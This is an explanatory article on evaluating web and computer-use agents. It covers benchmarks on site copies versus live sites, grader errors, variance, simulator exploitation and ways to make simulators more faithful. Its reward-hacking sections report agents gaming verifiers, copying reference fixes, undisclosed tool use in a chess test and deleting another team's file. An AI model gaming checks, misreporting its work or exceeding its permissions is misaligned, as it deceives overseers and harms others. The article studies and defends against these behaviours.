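*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested four methods that let agents save procedures they have learned on a site and reuse them later. The 355 tasks used GitLab, Magento and WordPress, which are programs for managing code, online shops and websites. Average success fell most when dialog boxes blocked the page, from 41.0% on unaltered pages to 18.7%. It was 35.2% when the layout or page code changed. Switching to a different version or visual theme of the same program reduced success from 46.4% to 35.5%.

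Pop-ups lowered scores by 22 points in this test but by 11 in StressWeb. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually responded correctly to harmless pop-ups that had a close button. The effect probably depends on how often pop-ups appear and how hard they are to dismiss. Their content matters too. When Kara and colleagues used a pop-up offering free bitcoin, the GPT-4o agent clicked the button to accept in 97% of tasks.

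In these two comparisons, agents' performance fell least when a page looked different or had messier code, and most when a familiar action stopped working. Screenshot-based agents may be an exception, because their results varied a lot between designs in TimeWarp. The ranking also depends on how strong and frequent the researchers made each change. On the live web, a mild but common problem such as a slow page could cause more failures in total than a rare false confirmation.

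## Web and computer-use agents on copies and on live systems

An agent's score on a copy of a website can differ from its score on live sites for reasons unrelated to how realistic the copy is. One set of tasks may be easier, a grader may make mistakes, or one of the results may be a lucky run. Most published comparisons don't separate these causes, and two of the largest drops in score didn't involve moving from a copy to a live system.

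### Tests on copies

In 2022, Yao and colleagues released WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a written request. WebArena followed in 2023 with several kinds of site. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) contains imitations of 11 popular services and 112 tasks for agents to do on them. One of these imitations, OpenDining, is a copy of the booking site OpenTable, where an agent can search for a table by time and party size and reserve it.

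On the REAL sites, prices, availability and the date never change. The user has already logged in, and there are no CAPTCHAs. When the agent finishes, a program compares the site's stored data with its starting state and awards a point only if every required change matches exactly. A language model grades the answers to tasks that ask for information. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that does not exist, to test whether the agent reports the problem. Researchers can also switch on errors and delays. When the test was released in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 41.07%, which is now well out of date.

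OSWorld gives an agent a complete desktop inside a virtual machine that researchers can restore to a saved state. The desktop runs real programs, such as LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP, so the software has no reality gap. Only the files, accounts and requests are artificial. A corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*. Eight of them use Google Drive and need manual configuration, so some testers leave them out.

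*OSWorld 2.0* relies more heavily on copies, using 31 self-hosted sites for its 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. New emails or chat messages can arrive while the agent works, and a simulated user can answer its questions.

### Tests on live sites and with real users

WebVoyager sends agents to 15 live websites and uses a language model to judge the results. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) present Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, drawn partly from an older collection, Mind2Web. When they checked 650 of the older tasks, 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. They plan to replace tasks that stop working, which keeps the test usable, but scores from different years may cover slightly different tasks.

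Live tests also exclude some sites and tasks. Xue and colleagues dropped sites with strong bot protection because agents could not complete the tasks there. Tasks that involve making purchases or sending messages to real people are also unsuitable for live tests.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks from real users, who set up a Windows or Linux computer in the cloud, open websites or upload files, and write a request. Two anonymous agents then attempt it on identical machines. The user watches recordings of both, marks whether each was correct and picks the better one. After filtering, the data contained 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents. Such requests are more varied than a researcher's list, but nobody can write an automatic check for them in advance.

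### Separating the causes of a difference

Let S(E, T, g) be an agent's average success rate over many runs in environment E, on task set T, according to grader g. Suppose a copy-based test uses tasks T₁ and grader g₁, and a live test uses T₂ and g₂. If h is a careful human grader, the difference between the two scores is:

```
S(copy, T₁, g₁) − S(live, T₂, g₂)
  =  S(copy, T₁, g₁) − S(copy, T₁, h)    errors of the copy's grader
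  +  S(copy, T₁, h)  − S(copy, T₂, h)    difference in tasks
  +  S(copy, T₂, h)  − S(live, T₂, h)    difference in environment
  +  S(live, T₂, h)  − S(live, T₂, g₂)   errors of the live grader
```

Only the third line is the performance gap between the copy and the live system. Chance also affects published scores, which usually come from one or a few runs rather than a true average. The formula assumes that the agent stays the same, including the software that feeds screenshots to the model and carries out its clicks.

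The difference between a live site and a copy is hard to measure because the live tasks must also be possible on the copy. Nobody has copies of all 136 sites in Online-Mind2Web, for example, so its scores can't be compared directly with scores for the same tasks on copies.

### A 60-point drop between two live tests

By early 2025, some developers reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web and had at least two people judge each run. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%, including Browser Use at 30.0%, whose developers had reported one of the WebVoyager results near 90%.

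WebVoyager also uses live sites, so moving from copied sites to live ones cannot have caused this drop of about 60 points. Online-Mind2Web covers many more sites, some of which may be harder for agents to use, but the tasks themselves seem to explain much of the drop.

To test how easy the tasks were, Xue and colleagues wrote a minimal agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web. To prevent this shortcut in the main experiment, they started each agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google.

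Agents also did worse on longer tasks. On live tasks that take a person at most five steps, Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90.4% of the time and Operator 83.1%, close to the rates that developers had reported on WebVoyager. Averaged over all six agents, success was 31.6 percentage points lower on tasks of six to ten steps, and another 15.4 points lower on longer ones. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, such as a wrong price range.

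Agents also ranked differently when real users made the requests. In Computer Agent Arena, users marked 52.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts as correct but only 37.4% of Operator's, although Operator had done better on Online-Mind2Web. Wang and colleagues sorted 1,000 requests by whether they resembled OSWorld tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both groups, while UI-TARS-1.5 did relatively better on the requests that resembled OSWorld. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed tests reward agents for fitting a narrow range of tasks.

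### Grading errors

WebVoyager's automatic judge, using GPT-4o, agreed with people on only 73.9% of the Online-Mind2Web runs. One main cause was that the judge often marked a run as successful when the agent's closing message described results it had not achieved.

The effect of such errors depends on how good the agent is. If a judge wrongly passes a share f of failed runs and wrongly fails a share m of successful ones, an agent with a true success rate p receives:

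```
measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f
```

If a judge passes 25% of failed runs and rejects 5% of successful ones, an agent with a true success rate of 30% scores 46%, while an agent with a true rate of 80% scores 81%. A lenient judge therefore raises weak agents' scores the most and makes agents look more alike than they are.

Agreement rates also limit how much of a drop grading errors can explain. For Browser Use, the GPT-4o judge agreed with people in 71.3% of runs, so even if every disagreement was a false pass, it raised the score by at most 28.7 points. If its error rate was similar on WebVoyager's own tasks, grading errors could explain at most about half of the 60-point drop. The judge was probably more accurate there because WebVoyager's tasks are simpler, in which case grading errors could explain even less.

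Graders on copies also make mistakes, which can lower the score. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 recorded runs by web agents, with human verdicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on WebArena, the official program reported 30.8% success, while people judged 55.1% successful. Across four models, the program and people differed by an average of 12.2 points. Although the program was too strict overall, people judged about a fifth of the runs it passed to be failures.

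A checking program often accepts only one exact end state, even if a user would accept several. *OSWorld 2.0* looked for this problem by having people solve each task and by inspecting agents' runs. It also looked for checks that accept wrong results. For example, one task asks for the shortest walking route, but a program that checks only the stops along the way would also accept a driving route. The tasks have about 27 separate checks on average, and a language model decides 11.5% of the total score.

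### One model, five scores

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part in several of these tests in 2025, which makes it possible to compare scores without changing the underlying model.

| Test | Where it ran | Who judged | Success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copies | Program | 30.8% | Xue and colleagues |
| WebArena, same runs | Copies | People | 55.1% | Xue and colleagues |
| REAL | Copies | Program and language model | 41.1% | Garg and colleagues |
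| Online-Mind2Web | Live sites | People | 56.3% | Xue and colleagues |
| Computer Agent Arena | Cloud computers | Users | 52.3% | Wang and colleagues |

When people judged the results, the model scored about the same on WebArena's copies of websites as on live sites. The tasks and the agent software differed, so this does not show that the environments were equally difficult. Comparing the grading program's 30.8% on WebArena with the 56.3% from Online-Mind2Web would make live websites look much easier than copies, but most of that difference comes from using a different grader.

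Agent software can matter as much as the grader. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Online-Mind2Web, but used the Browser-Use software instead of Anthropic's own, and reports a score of 38.3%, 18 points below the 56.3% in the table. The grading and the date of the test may explain part of the difference. When Xue and colleagues replaced the human judges with their own automatic one, the score for the original runs fell from 56.3% to 47.3%.

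OpenAI's results differ even more. Operator succeeded on 61.3% of live tasks, but the model it runs on, Computer-Using Agent, scored 7.14% on the REAL copies. Garg and colleagues watched the model's runs and found that it was often distracted by irrelevant details and left out the last steps of several tasks. A realistic copy should not be that much harder than the live web, so the way they connected the model to the test probably explains part of the low score.

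### Chance variation between runs

Desktop software can behave differently from one run to the next, even after a reset. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes two runs of one task that matched for four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores. A slow-loading window or an unrelated dialog box can change what the same click does.

Differences between runs on individual tasks partly cancel out over a whole test. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks, giving it only screenshots. The model passed 52.5% both times, but its result changed on 17.3% of the tasks, or about 48. If each change is equally likely to go either way, two such runs will typically differ by about seven tasks, or 2.5 percentage points. That is enough to reorder two similar agents on a leaderboard, but far too little to explain a drop of 60 points.

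Strong agents can be more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 OSWorld tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 of them in all five attempts, two in four attempts and six in none. Running the agent again would probably not fix those six failures.

Training adds a larger source of variation. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) tried to correct specific mistakes of a computer-use agent on copies of five websites. On the copy of the job site Indeed, the agent never clicked the filter for remote jobs because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. The researchers repeated the corrective training five times. On screenshots from new runs, the resulting agents chose the right action 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey had concluded from 0 successes in 14 that training could not correct this mistake.

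When Sahu and Pandey retested the same trained agent, its score did not change. They scored its responses to saved screenshots, where no page can load slowly, so this does not contradict the variation that *GUI-HARVEST* found in complete runs. Most of the variation in Sahu and Pandey's scores came from which examples were in the training data and from uncontrolled differences between training runs. They estimate that, with this much variation, a single comparison would show a true improvement of 7.7 points as a decline in 33–44% of cases.

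That estimate applies to the harder corrections. Teaching the agent to stop once it had placed an order worked in 97% of cases, with little variation. Luck in training may explain a difference between two agents trained separately and compared on a copy, but not a difference between one finished agent's results on a copy and on the live site, because the agent is the same in both places.

A small test gives an imprecise result. On REAL, which has 112 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.07% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.39%, a difference of three tasks.

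### Comparisons that isolate the environment

WebShop provides the most direct transfer test. Yao and colleagues ran agents trained in the simulated shop on Amazon and eBay without further training, with some success on both. The agents and the type of request stayed the same, so a lower score on the live sites would mostly reflect the change of environment, but it could also reflect the different products available. WebShop's products came from Amazon, so a request written for one of them may have no exact match on eBay. Missing products also lower human scores on the same requests, so comparing agents with humans helps account for this. The agents were small models trained for shopping, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

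Experiments that add faults to a copy, such as the one by Yin and colleagues, also keep the agent, tasks and grader fixed, but they measure the effect of the faults the researchers chose, not the whole difference between a copy and the live site.

The other comparisons in this section do not isolate the effect of the environment. REAL and Online-Mind2Web also differ in their tasks, graders and usually agent software. OSWorld and Computer Agent Arena use similar machines but different tasks and judges, so a reversal in ranking between them is mostly evidence about tasks.

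A cleaner test would run one agent on both OpenDining and OpenTable, with the same requests and human judges. Using the same requests would also make the result more precise. With 112 different tasks on each site and success rates near 50%, a difference below about 13 points could easily be due to chance. If the tasks are the same, and 17% of them change result between runs as in *ComponentBench*, that threshold falls to about 8 points. Repeated runs would lower it further. On the live site, the test would still have to either cancel every booking afterwards or stop before the final click, which would miss any problem in the last step.

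### Scores in late 2026

Agents now complete most of OSWorld's short desktop tasks. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified in a single run, and the best complete agent system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the OSWorld team's own results. GPT-6 Astra's results from five attempts at 50 OSWorld tasks work out to full success in about 87% of runs. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

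Long tasks are still much harder. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Both tests run on resettable machines, so this 63-point drop, like the one from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web, does not measure the gap between copies and live systems. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, because a task counts as complete only if it passes every check. On average, Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit. It often carried out individual actions correctly but lost track of a stated requirement or missed a message that arrived partway through.

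Progress on these tasks has been fast. Opus 4.8 had the best result when the test came out in June 2026. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 41.7% under the same all-or-nothing scoring, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*.

The live-web scores are older. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports results for 12 models on Online-Mind2Web, where GPT-5 had the highest score, 42.3%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so this result is a poor guide to what Claude Fable or GPT-6 can do on live sites. The newer models have improved greatly on resettable tests, and much of that improvement probably carries over, since reading a form or keeping track of a request works the same way on a live site. But a higher OSWorld score does not show how much slow pages, bot checks and unfamiliar layouts reduce their performance.

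*OSWorld 2.0* also makes its tasks, websites and recorded runs public, so developers can train agents on the same sites that the test uses. An agent that improves by learning the quirks of those 31 copies may not improve on the live services they imitate.

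## How training exploits errors in the simulator

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the score in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Training can therefore steer a policy towards simulator errors that a randomly chosen policy would almost never encounter.

Suppose a robot holds a hammer between two fingers. Because the simulated friction is too high, each finger has to press with only 3.1 newtons in simulation but with 4.9 in reality. A policy that presses with 6 newtons succeeds in both. If the designer subtracts a little reward for effort, to spare the motors, training will lower the force until it is just above 3.1 newtons, where the hammer stays put in simulation but falls in reality. The friction error does no harm until training lowers the force below 4.9 newtons.

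Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that running that policy on a real robot can endanger the robot and people nearby.

### Selection favours overrated policies

Even a simulator that is right on average can mislead a developer who picks the policy with the highest simulated return. Suppose 100 policies each have a true average return of 0.50, and the simulator misjudges each one by an independent error drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The policy that scores highest will almost always be one that the simulator overrates. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen policy will appear to score about 0.75, but its true average return is still 0.50.

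Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It is less severe when the policies' true returns differ. If those returns vary as much as the simulator's errors, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best-looking policy appears to score about 0.85 but really scores about 0.68, so half of the apparent gain is real. If they vary only half as much as the errors, a fifth of the gain is real. The problem probably gets worse late in training, when the remaining candidates are close in quality and the simulator's errors determine which one is selected.

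A larger search also increases the overestimate, though only slowly if the errors follow a bell curve. The best of 10 equal policies would appear to score 0.65, and the best of 10,000 about 0.89. But errors from software bugs don't follow a bell curve. Suppose one policy in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it the maximum score of 1. The bug adds only 0.00005 to the average score across all policies, and a search of 100 policies has a 1% chance of including one that triggers it. A search of 100,000 will almost certainly include one, and will then select it over every policy that doesn't trigger the bug. A simulator that was good enough for a small training run may therefore fail in a large one.

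An error that all policies share, such as overrating each one by 0.10, doesn't change which policy is chosen. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is shared by all 100 policies, selection inflates the winner's score by about 0.13 instead of 0.25. The shared part can still make every score too high or too low, and testing more policies in the same simulator will never reveal it.

Successive policies in a training run are small variations on one another, so they share most of their errors. A run that tries a million policies therefore searches much more narrowly than a million independent draws would. But reinforcement learning also guides the search. Once a policy gains a little from an error, the next update makes that behaviour more likely, and later policies gain more. The hammer grip moves towards 3.1 newtons through a series of these small gains.

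### Physics bugs

Some of the best-known cases come from Karl Sims, who evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures in 1994. Lehman, Clune and colleagues retell them in their collection *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors from the simulator's time steps built up, which gave the creatures free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures bred for jumping exploited a fault in the collision code and shot into the air by knocking two of their own corners together in a certain way.

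Reinforcement learning later produced similar results. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding the box it stood on. Hiders learned to force the ramps out of the arena by exploiting the contact physics, so that seekers could not use them.

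Errors that look normal in simulation, such as a grip that is slightly too weak, are more likely to reach a real robot than errors anyone would notice in a recording, such as a seeker surfing on a box.

### Faulty verifiers

A software agent can exploit errors in the verifier to satisfy it without doing the intended work, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, if a verifier gives the reward whenever the agent's last message reports a booking, the agent can earn it without opening the restaurant's site.

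In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three verifiers with human verdicts on two sets of web runs, one of 140 and one of 106. The verifiers included WebJudge, an automatic judge that Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, and Rosset and colleagues' own Universal Verifier.

| Verifier | Failed runs it passed (first set, second set) | Successful runs it rejected (first set, second set) |
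|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebJudge | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

In training, wrongly passing a failure usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting a success, which wastes an episode, because it teaches the agent to fail in the same way again. If an agent actually succeeds in 20% of its episodes, then at the rates from the first set, 70% of the episodes that WebVoyager's judge rewarded would be failures, compared with about 6% for the Universal Verifier. Training would then produce more of the failures that pass most easily, so a verifier's error rate is probably higher after training than the rate measured before it.

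A stronger model alone did not solve the problem. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, it passed only 10% of the failed runs in the first set but rejected 44% of the successful ones. They credit their own verifier's results to its design. The verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, before it receives the run, so the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them precedence over the agent's claims.

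GPT-5's success rate on WebVoyager was 90.6% according to the original judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably in between, since the new verifier rejects a lot of correct work. Some of those rejections may be justified, though, because human annotators who read the verifier's reasoning changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure.

Verifiers that are ordinary programs have different weaknesses. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), τ-bench, a test in which agents use tools to help customers, counts empty responses as successes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws systematically in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They used BenchJack, a coding agent that reads a benchmark's code and tries to get the highest score without solving any tasks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten well-known benchmarks,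 including WebArena and OSWorld, and found 219 separate flaws. WebArena's main flaw was that an agent could reach the reference answers, while OSWorld's verifier relied on information that the agent could alter.

BenchJack was looking for exploits and could read the verifier's code, so its scores show what is possible, not what agents usually do. But agents also cheat unprompted. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that reportedly solved 81.4% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's history. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination", because the agent uses information it would not have in the real setting.

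### How often agents cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and checked every run for cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without cheating.

The security company Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

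Cheating rates vary widely between models, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The results don't show which differences in training caused the drop. Small differences between models mean little, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan defines cheating to include crossing a boundary the agent should respect, as well as fooling a verifier. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

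Unclear instructions can inflate measured rates of reward hacking. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would test its "ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. The first instruction arguably allowed the program, since OpenAI trains the model to use tools, but that doesn't explain why the model didn't disclose it.

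Reported rates of cheating can also be too low, because they include only the cheating that was detected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

An agent can pick up a cheat without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Reinforcement learning can have a more lasting effect, such as teaching an agent to seek reward or approval in general.

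### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to tell the agent not to cheat. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Instructions also don't change the reward, so if cheating still earns full reward in training, the agent has an incentive to ignore them.

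Developers can instead attack the verifier themselves and fix the flaws they find. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds on those four, the share was below 10% on each. BenchJack found no remaining exploits on WebArena and OSWorld, though it may have missed some. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the verifier in the same process need to be redesigned, because patching could not stop the agent from interfering with the verifier.

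A more careful verifier takes more work to build and run. An expert took three weeks of experiments to develop the Universal Verifier, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that checks each run with tens of tool and model calls, about ten times as many as a single-call judge. This verifier gives no verdict where it lacks evidence, so some runs produce no training signal.

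Stricter checks also reject more correct work. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a computer-use agent trained only on runs that pass three verifiers, which check correctness, efficiency and whether the agent consulted the user before critical steps. If each verifier independently rejected 20% of good runs, about half of the good runs would pass all three. Existing verifiers already reject some correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 16 of 150 supposed failures were correct, eight of them on OSWorld.

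Another approach is to design tasks so that cheating is difficult or easy to detect. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates websites that compute a unique code from everything the agent has done on the site, and the agent has to report the code to pass. The sites also encrypt their data and give misleading codes for wrong results. Only 934 of the 1,260 generated tasks passed a check that they were solvable, and the rest were discarded, though the protections did not necessarily cause the failures. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but can miss others.

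For physical systems, a developer can keep a second simulator out of training and use it only for testing. If its errors are independent of the first one's, the policy that appeared to score 0.75 will score about 0.50 there, revealing that the first score was inflated. This requires building and maintaining another simulator, and the test works only for errors that the two don't share. If both treat rubber fingertips as rigid, a policy that relies on rigid fingertips will pass in both. The second simulator also stops being an independent test if the developer uses it to choose policies, although choosing by the average of the two scores would reduce the winner's apparent score from 0.75 to about 0.68. Domain randomisation applies a similar idea during training by varying the simulator so that a policy cannot rely on one particular error.

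A developer can also penalise the agent for entering states that the simulator models poorly. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) do this for learned world models in *MOPO*, where the agent trains on a reduced reward:

```
r_penalised(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)
```

Here r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one policy has a predicted return of 0.75 and a total penalty of 0.20, and another has a predicted return of 0.65 and a total penalty of 0.05. After subtracting the penalties, the second policy now scores higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.55.

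The penalty makes the agent cautious, so it may miss a better strategy because the model has little data on it. The penalty also depends on an accurate error estimate. Yu and colleagues train several models and use the largest uncertainty among them, but models trained on the same recordings can all be wrong in the same place with low estimated uncertainty. An ordinary physics simulator gives no estimate of its own error, so engineers have to set the limits by hand. In its hide-and-seek project, for example, OpenAI penalised agents for leaving the play area, because without the penalty some learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly.

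## Making the simulator more faithful

Developers can try to correct a simulator's errors instead of steering an agent away from them. They can't correct every error, so they have to decide which ones matter. Aljalbout and colleagues advise engineers to start by modelling the variables relevant to the application.

### Faithful to what?

A simulator can be accurate enough for one task but not for another. A robot that hammers nails by feel needs realistic friction, but the colour of the workshop walls makes no difference. If the robot finds the hammer with a camera, the simulated lighting matters too.

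The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that imitates how software responds, and a test that scores such imitations against real responses. If an agent opens a file it has just written, the simulated contents must match exactly. The version number of a preinstalled program only has to be plausible, and a timestamp only needs the right format and range. This division is sensible, but it depends on the task. A plausible but wrong version number is harmless unless the agent has to install something that requires a particular version.

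Developers building training sites are often tempted to copy a real site's appearance and leave out most of its behaviour. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that a site with fake buttons teaches an agent a "happy path", which fails as soon as a real site behaves less predictably. A training site also needs many records and varied layouts, because agents overfit easily.

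### System identification

System identification means estimating the real system's properties from its behaviour and entering them in the simulator. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes the procedure for legged robots. Engineers hold the robot in the air, send its joints a series of target positions and record how the joints actually move. They then start 4,096 copies of the simulated robot, each with different guesses for the unknown properties, and replay the same targets in all of them. Each copy gets an error score:

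```
error = (1/k) · Σ ‖ q_real(i) − q_sim(i) ‖²
```

Here q(i) is the list of joint positions at time step i, and k is the number of steps. An evolutionary search reduces the error by repeatedly varying the better guesses. It typically fits about 49 numbers. That count matches a robot with twelve joints, where each joint has an inertia, two friction values and a position offset, and the whole robot has one delay. A policy trained in the fitted simulator then runs on the real robot without further training.

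A good match does not guarantee that the estimates are right, because different properties can produce the same motion. A joint with twice the inertia and twice the damping moves identically if its motor controller is also twice as strong. Recordings of the joint moving freely cannot distinguish the two cases, but the joints could behave differently once the robot pushes against the ground. *Towards bridging the gap* avoids this by treating the controller's strength as known. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) instead designs test motions in which different properties have distinguishable effects. In tests on simulated robots, this improved the estimates and the transfer of policies. On a real humanoid, the Booster K1, it produced a model that matched the robot's measured motion better.

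Engineers also have to choose which measurements to match between the simulator and the real robot. *SimVLA* (2026), a study of mobile robots with arms, compares joint angles and also the position and orientation of the robot's hand, because the policy commands the hand. A one-degree error at the shoulder of a one-metre arm moves the hand about 1.7 centimetres, which can be enough to miss a handle. Running 4,096 simulations at once reduced the fitting time from hours to minutes.

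The robot is usually easier to measure than the objects it will handle. In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a study of robot hands, researchers moved the real joints back and forth at several speeds and fitted the joints' stiffness and damping. During training, they varied the robot's properties only slightly but varied the objects' properties a lot.

System identification can only adjust effects that the simulator already includes, as *Learning on the Fly* (2025) notes. If a simulator treats rubber fingertips as rigid, no friction value will make them soft. The search may still find a friction value that compensates for the missing softness in the recorded motions, but that value can be badly wrong for other motions.

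### Learned corrections

When the simulator's equations are wrong, engineers can train a neural network to correct its output. This network is called a *residual model*, because it learns the error that remains after the simulator has made its prediction. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives the basic formula:

```
f_real(s, a) ≈ f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a)
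```

For a state s and an action a, f_sim is the simulator's predicted next state and g is the learned correction. *ASAP* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, explains how to train g. The real robot carries out a series of actions while its sensors record the resulting states. Engineers replay the actions in the simulator and train g on the differences between the real and simulated states. Because small errors build up, they can compare states several steps later instead of only at the next step. They then freeze g, add its output to every simulation step and continue training the policy in the corrected simulator.

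ASAP's own method corrects the simulator's input instead. If a real motor is weaker than the simulated one, the network reduces each command before the simulator applies it, so the simulated motor moves like the real one. Because the physics engine still computes the next state, impossible results, such as a foot inside the floor, are less likely than if a network altered the state directly. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), the method transferred agile whole-body skills to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The same survey describes a narrower correction from 2019, in which a learned network replaced only the motor model of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Policies trained that way worked immediately on the real robot, including those for getting up after a fall.

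A residual model's accuracy depends on its recordings. If the real robot only walked in them, the correction for jumping is a guess, and further training may well push the policy into states where that guess is wrong. *World Translation* (2026) adds that both kinds of correction rely on recent observations to reveal any hidden cause. A robot's last few steps may reveal a weak battery, but not a slippery patch it hasn't reached yet. Most earlier corrections were also designed for states that a short list of numbers could fully describe, according to *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025). That works for a drone's position and speed, but not for a camera image of a cluttered kitchen.

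### Building a simulator from recordings

Unlike the methods so far, which start from an existing simulator, *real-to-sim* reconstruction builds the simulated scene from real data. Software estimates the shapes of objects from photographs or video, then their moving parts and physical properties, and finally how the scene looks from any camera position. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that moving parts are especially hard to infer because a recording rarely shows all of them in motion. If nobody opens a drawer while the camera is running, the software has no direct evidence that it is a drawer or of how far it slides.

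RialTo, a 2024 system covered in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, reconstructs a real scene in simulation from a scan, adds human demonstrations, and improves the policy there with reinforcement learning. Across eight tasks, its policies were over 67 percentage points more robust than a baseline that only imitated demonstrations. Because the baseline didn't practise in simulation at all, the gain measures the value of practising in a reconstruction and doesn't measure how accurate the reconstruction was.

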